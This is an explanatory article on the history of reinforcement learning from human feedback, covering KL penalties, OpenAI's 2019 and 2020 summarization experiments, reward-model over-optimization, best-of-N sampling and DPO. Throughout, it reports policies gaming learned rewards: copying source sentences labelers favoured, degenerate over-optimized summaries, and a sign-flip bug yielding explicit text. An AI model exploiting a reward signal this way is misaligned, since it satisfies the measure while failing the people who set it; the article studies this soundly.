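*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. It also points out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect. The penalty therefore helps keep outputs varied and also limits the effect of errors in the reward model.

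Runs with the same β could end up at different distances from the original model, so for some experiments the researchers chose a target distance and had the program raise β when the policy was too far from the original model and lower it when the policy was too close. The target for positive text was 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm). At that distance, a typical output is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the original model. For a 24-token continuation, this is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

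The penalty became the most common addition to the training objective, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, policies trained against a learned judge with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 all showed similar reward hacking when a stronger judge evaluated them. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that the penalty helps a model stay factual and well calibrated but restricts gains in reasoning, because it grows without limit for tokens to which the original model assigns very low probability. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty may be unnecessary where a program can check the answers, since there is no learned reward to protect.

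### Continuing a story in a given style

In the two style tasks, the policy continued excerpts from novels. Labelers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. For the evaluation, three labelers judged the outputs for each of 1,024 excerpts by majority vote.

Policies trained on 5,000 comparisons beat the untuned model on 88% of excerpts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 comparisons barely helped further, with the resulting policies beating the 5,000-comparison versions 52% and 53% of the time. The sentiment policy also won 77% of the time against one trained on the review classifier, so training on a few thousand human comparisons worked better than training on an existing measure of positive sentiment.

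Offline collection did as well as online collection. Policies trained on online labels beat those trained on offline labels 50% and 52% of the time. In Pong, continued labeling had been essential. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that offline collection may have been enough here because the style tasks need so little data. Earlier work at OpenAI had shown that language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples.

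### Summarizing posts and news articles

The researchers used two collections of texts with human-written reference summaries. TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") contains Reddit posts with summaries by the people who posted them, and CNN/Daily Mail contains news articles. The policy took up to 500 tokens as input and generated a summary of up to 75 tokens. The main models trained on 60,000 four-way comparisons, collected during training.

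Researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts how many of the reference summary's words and short phrases also appear in the new one. A concurrent study, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles. ROUGE can rank whole systems reliably, but its correlation with the ratings of individual summaries was only about 0.3, and most of the summaries with high ROUGE scores were not good. A reward model trained on the ratings reached a correlation of about 0.5 without using the reference summaries. People rated summaries from two systems trained with this reward model above those from systems trained with ROUGE, though the tests covered only 30 and 20 articles.

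Ziegler and colleagues worked with larger models and far more labels. They compared their policy with lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences. The table shows how often labelers preferred the policy trained on 60,000 online labels.

| Compared with | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised baseline, then 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
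| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Same method, 60,000 offline labels | 64% | 65% |
| Same method, 30,000 online labels | 40% | 62% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

It is strange that the model beat human writers but lost to copying the first three sentences. The ranking by ROUGE was also reversed. The policy scored below the supervised baseline on both datasets, and combining supervised training with human labels scored above both the policy and the baseline. Doubling the labels from 30,000 appeared to make the TL;DR policy worse, which shows how noisy the evaluation was. Each version came from a single expensive training run.

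The policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/Daily Mail. The version that began with supervised training did so 6% and 30% of the time.

The copying was somewhat selective. On TL;DR, 28% of the policy's summaries began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". Ziegler and colleagues therefore call the models "smart copiers", but note that untuned GPT-2 also skips such openings, so training with the reward model may have taught the policy only to copy.

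Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 from each dataset and found that the source supported 26 of the policy's summaries on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/Daily Mail. The figures were 11 and 20 for the combined version, and only 6 on each dataset for untuned GPT-2. Models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences into false statements.

### Why labelers preferred copying

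The first of the paper's two explanations is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to mark down summaries that included information missing from the text, but did not mention copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and labelers rewarded those summaries because they were accurate. This explains why the policy copied, but not why labelers preferred copied text to the reference summaries. OpenAI reports that the researchers found the references accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

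The other explanation is that labelers took a shortcut. Checking whether a summary copies the source is much faster than judging its quality, so a labeler in a hurry could pick whichever one copies. This would explain why labelers preferred copied summaries to human-written references, including lead-3's wins over them (97% and 89%). It does not explain why lead-3 beat the policy on CNN/Daily Mail, where both copied nearly everything. Labelers must have noticed some other difference there, perhaps that news articles put their main points first. Some of the Reddit references were also bad. One printed in the paper reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a careful labeler could reasonably prefer a copied sentence to that.

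The researchers also measured how often two people picked the same option out of four:

| Pair | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On TL;DR, labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which is consistent with labelers sharing a shortcut that the researchers did not use. This evidence is weak because the margins of error are up to five points, and the paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, which would reverse the pattern.

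Whichever explanation is right, this failure differs from the reward hacking in the Atari experiments, where the reward model was wrong. Here the reward model predicted the labelers' choices well enough for the policy to produce summaries they preferred, but those choices did not match what the researchers wanted. An evaluation by the same pool of labelers could not reveal the problem, so the researchers had to read the summaries themselves.

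### Lessons the researchers drew

Online collection gave the best results on summarization, but it was hard to run. A bug in the labeling, the reward model or the policy training could break the whole run. Labels also had to come back within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them. Scale AI tested its labelers with questions that had agreed answers, but these used text from the original model, so labelers could distinguish them from the real questions as the policy changed. By the time the system identified a poor labeler, it might already have used that person's answers.

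Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model between rounds. Labeling can then proceed more slowly, which leaves time for quality control, and researchers can debug each part separately. A policy can still exploit the frozen reward model, but only until the next round of labels. OpenAI adopted this approach in 2020 and also supervised labelers more closely.

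The researchers tried to use a single network as both the policy and the reward model, hoping that the reward model would improve along with the policy and become harder to exploit. This failed because the policy trained on two million outputs and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels. Keeping the reward model accurate would have taken many passes over the same labels, which leads to overfitting.

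**Comparing summaries is ambiguous.** A labeler may have to choose between a summary that omits the main point and one that gets a name wrong, and honest people will weigh these faults differently. The paper suggests asking labelers to describe or correct a summary's faults instead. People who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that each one is real.

A mistake in one revision of the code flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping the reward alone would normally have produced incoherent text, but with both flipped, training favored the lowest-rated text while the penalty kept it fluent. The best policy became proportional to $\rho\,e^{-r/\beta}$. Because the instructions for the sentiment task told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

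The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeler stop a training run, as Toyota's assembly workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

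## Summaries preferred to human-written ones, 2020

OpenAI's next paper returned to the Reddit summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, made several changes to the 2019 method:

- They collected labels in large batches and retrained the models between batches.
- They trained the labelers themselves and monitored their work throughout.
- Labelers compared two summaries at a time instead of four.
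- The models were built like GPT-3, with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters, up from 774 million. The policy and the reward model both started from a supervised baseline.
- The value network became separate from the policy. PPO uses this network to predict the final reward while a summary is still being written, so that it can tell whether the result was better or worse than expected. In 2019 the two had shared parameters, and early errors in the value predictions could damage the policy's command of language.

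The researchers filtered the TL;DR dataset to 123,169 posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts are requests for relationship advice.

The procedure has three steps, which can be repeated:

1. For each post, the researchers gather summaries from several sources, such as the current policy, the supervised baseline and the person who wrote the post. Labelers compare them in pairs.
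2. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. PPO trains the policy on a million summaries scored by the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised baseline.

If $y_w$ is the summary the labeler chose and $y_l$ the other one, the reward model's loss is

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

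This is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to whole summaries. OpenAI released the 64,832 comparisons, and other researchers used them in many of the later tests described below.

### Training the labelers

In 2019 the labelers had rewarded copying, which the researchers did not want. This time OpenAI hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. New labelers went through a paid trial in which they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

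Labelers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who had already seen the post would miss. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

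On summaries from the 1.3B supervised baseline, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Given these margins, labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Over the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so these figures are not directly comparable with the four-way figures from 2019.

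Much of the remaining disagreement came from hard choices. In one example, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covered both of her worries but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second.

Stiennon and colleagues found that removing low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same data to test how agreement between labelers affects accuracy. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons, chosen for high agreement, low agreement, a representative mix, or at random. The mix gave the most accurate reward model and the low-agreement set the least accurate.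 Pairs that everyone agrees on often differ in obvious ways, so a reward model trained on them learns little about finer differences. However, the test set was a random sample that also had mixed agreement, which may have favored training data of the same kind.

### How good the summaries were

Labelers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The 6.7B policy did better still. Its summaries received the top score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the 6.7B supervised baseline.

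One post came from someone who got no shifts one week because they had forgotten to give their boss their schedule. The 6.7B supervised model wrote that the boss had scheduled the person for the wrong week. The 6.7B policy got this right, though the labeler rated the human-written reference slightly higher than either model's summary.

The copying problem had largely disappeared. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's two-word sequences that also appear in the post. It was 46% for the 6.7B policy, 49% for its supervised baseline and 61% for the same model before any fine-tuning. Better labeling may not be the only reason, because the 2019 policy that began with supervised training had also copied far less than the other 2019 policies.

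The policies learned to write summaries near the upper limit of 48 tokens, and longer summaries can cover more. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from the two summaries' sources and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate win rates at equal length. This lowered the policies' win rates against the references by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the 6.7B policy. Length explained about a third of the gap between that policy and its supervised baseline.

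The researchers also used the models trained on Reddit posts to summarize CNN/Daily Mail news articles, with no further training. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| System | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written references | 314 | 5.54 |
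| T5 (a Google model), supervised on news, 11B | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences (lead-3) | 475 | 6.23 |

The policy trained with feedback was rated nearly as highly as a model of the same size trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. Its longer summaries got higher ratings, so Stiennon and colleagues suggest that it would do even better if it wrote at greater length. That is plausible but untested, because it hardly ever wrote summaries as long as the news models' typical ones.

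As in 2019, labelers preferred lead-3 to the human-written reference summaries. This time, the researchers examined 20 cases of strong preference to find out why. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because the website's editors had written it for readers who had already seen the headline. In 10, it included facts that were not in the article. The labelers' choices were therefore mostly reasonable, and beating these references is weaker evidence of a good summary than it seems.

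### The missing comparison

The supervised baselines imitated whatever Reddit users had written, while the reward model learned from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. A fair test of comparisons against demonstrations would have required paying the same labelers to write summaries for the same number of hours, then training a model to imitate those summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would have cost too much. The 61% and 43% show that the whole method worked better than imitating the available summaries, but not that an hour spent comparing summaries is more useful than an hour spent writing them.

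In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used the released data to train a model to imitate only the summaries that labelers had preferred. The model did not improve significantly on the supervised baseline, so the comparisons appear to carry information that imitating the preferred summaries does not capture. But models wrote most of the preferred summaries, and summaries written by trained people might have been better examples.

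### Training too far against the reward model

To see how far they could safely optimize a policy, the researchers trained several against an earlier 1.3B reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the references. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the predicted reward kept rising but the labelers' ratings fell, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

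The most extreme policy was about 250 nats from the supervised baseline. For a post about a broken refrigerator it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by complaints and a misspelled plea for help. Most of its summaries followed the same template. They still gave the rough gist of the post, unlike the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got by training against a review classifier without a penalty.

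The reward model may have failed because its training data contained nothing like the text it was scoring. Only about 2,600 of the 47,000 training comparisons recorded in the paper included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy was only 1.8 nats from its supervised baseline.

The final reward models trained on a further batch of labels, which included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies 9 and 19 nats away from the baseline. The final 1.3B and 6.7B policies ended up within that range, 18 and 14 nats from their baselines. Collecting labels in batches thus let the reward models train on summaries from policies about as far from the baseline as the final ones.

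### Choosing the best of many summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also tried a method that needs no reinforcement learning. In *best-of-N sampling*, the supervised baseline writes *N* summaries and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Increasing *N* optimizes harder against the reward model, so this is a simple way to test any scoring method.

The distance from the baseline has a formula. Suppose every possible summary has a different score and a very small probability. Let *u* be the share of the baseline's summaries that score below a given one. For a single random summary, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of *N*, its density is $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is then

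$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

At *N* = 64, this gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. Reaching the 18 nats of the final 1.3B policy would take about 180 million summaries per post.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the samples rarely include duplicates, which is usually a reasonable assumption for summaries of several dozen tokens.

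The researchers compared their reward models with ROUGE, the word-overlap score, using best-of-*N* with *N* up to 2,048. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and its best result was much worse. ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. Its rankings matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised baselines but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on those from the 6.7B policy. The 6.7B reward model's rankings still matched labelers' preferences 62% of the time on that policy's summaries.

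At the same average reward, labelers rated best-of-N and PPO summaries about equally, but PPO had a much larger KL divergence from the baseline. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly two methods have optimized.

### What the reward model had learned

The researchers trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data came close to the accuracy of a single person predicting another's choice.

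The 6.7B reward model could also detect small changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, for example so that the wrong person ended a relationship, it scored the original higher 97% of the time.

In another test, labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people judged the results without knowing which version had been edited. The table shows how often each judge favored the edited version. The figures come from the paper's appendix and differ slightly from those in its main text.

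| Edit made the summary | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| All edits | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

People also favored the longer edits more often, but the reward models undervalued improvements that shortened a summary. Training a policy on such a reward model can lead it to write longer summaries than people want.

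The reward models also had smaller faults. On a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice, the 1.3B reward model usually scored a summary higher if the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end. The 6.7B model did so only about a quarter of the time. A similar flaw in the earlier 1.3B reward model may explain why the over-optimized policy ended so many summaries with a plea for help.

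### Measuring over-optimization

The 2020 curve came from a handful of policies, since every point needed new human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, smaller reward models trained on 90,000 of them, and the researchers then optimized policies against the small models while tracking the gold score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores followed

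$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they disappear. The best-of-N score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to results for *N* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

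Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could gain more before the score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making the policy larger did not make over-optimization worse.

Gao and colleagues' most surprising result was that, at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only kept the policy from moving as far, as stopping training earlier would have. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. Their setup could not have revealed a failure like the copying of 2019, because the gold model's judgments are correct by definition.

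Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the gains. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, the largest possible improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* outputs. As in best-of-N sampling, if quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2*M* random outputs exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$. By this formula, doubling OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons would raise the maximum gain by about 3%. Moving more than log *M* nats from the starting model brings no further gain and risks over-optimization.

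The proof assumes that comparing some outputs gives no information about the others, but neural networks are useful because they generalize. The formula still closely fit experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

### Reproductions and later use

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the summarization system with openly available models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, training each size four times. As in 2020, larger models gave more accurate reward models and better policies. The best 6.9B policy beat the human-written references nearly 80% of the time.

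However, GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, so this result does not directly confirm the 2020 findings about human preferences. GPT-3.5 favored the policies' longer summaries, although the policies beat the supervised models at every length.

Two of the four 1B runs over-optimized. They reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model and produced strings of words with no spaces, which beat the references less than 20% of the time. These runs still succeeded by the training objective, since their reward was higher even after subtracting the KL penalty. The penalty had the same weight as in OpenAI's main runs, so a weight that works for one model can fail for another.

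OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), as Gao and colleagues describe it, applied the same recipe to a broad range of written instructions.

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed how to leave out the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^* = \rho\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

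The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\rho(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\rho(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The policy can then be trained directly on the comparisons, without generating text or running reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's summarization data, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the references about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time.

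Huang and colleagues found that the reward implied by a DPO policy, which is trained without a separate reward model, predicted labelers' choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model did at all three model sizes. One possible reason is that a reward model can change its score by adjusting a single output, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. At β = 0.1, for instance, doubling the probability of the preferred summary and halving that of the other raises the predicted chance of the right choice only from 50% to 53%.

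DPO does not prevent over-optimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that win rates for DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4, rise and then fall as the policy moves away from its starting point. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits these results well.

Aouad and colleagues still call learning a reward from preferences, explicitly or implicitly (as in DPO), a typical part of training language models in 2026. They use learned reward models throughout their experiments but do not examine how much the leading laboratories rely on these models compared with other training signals.
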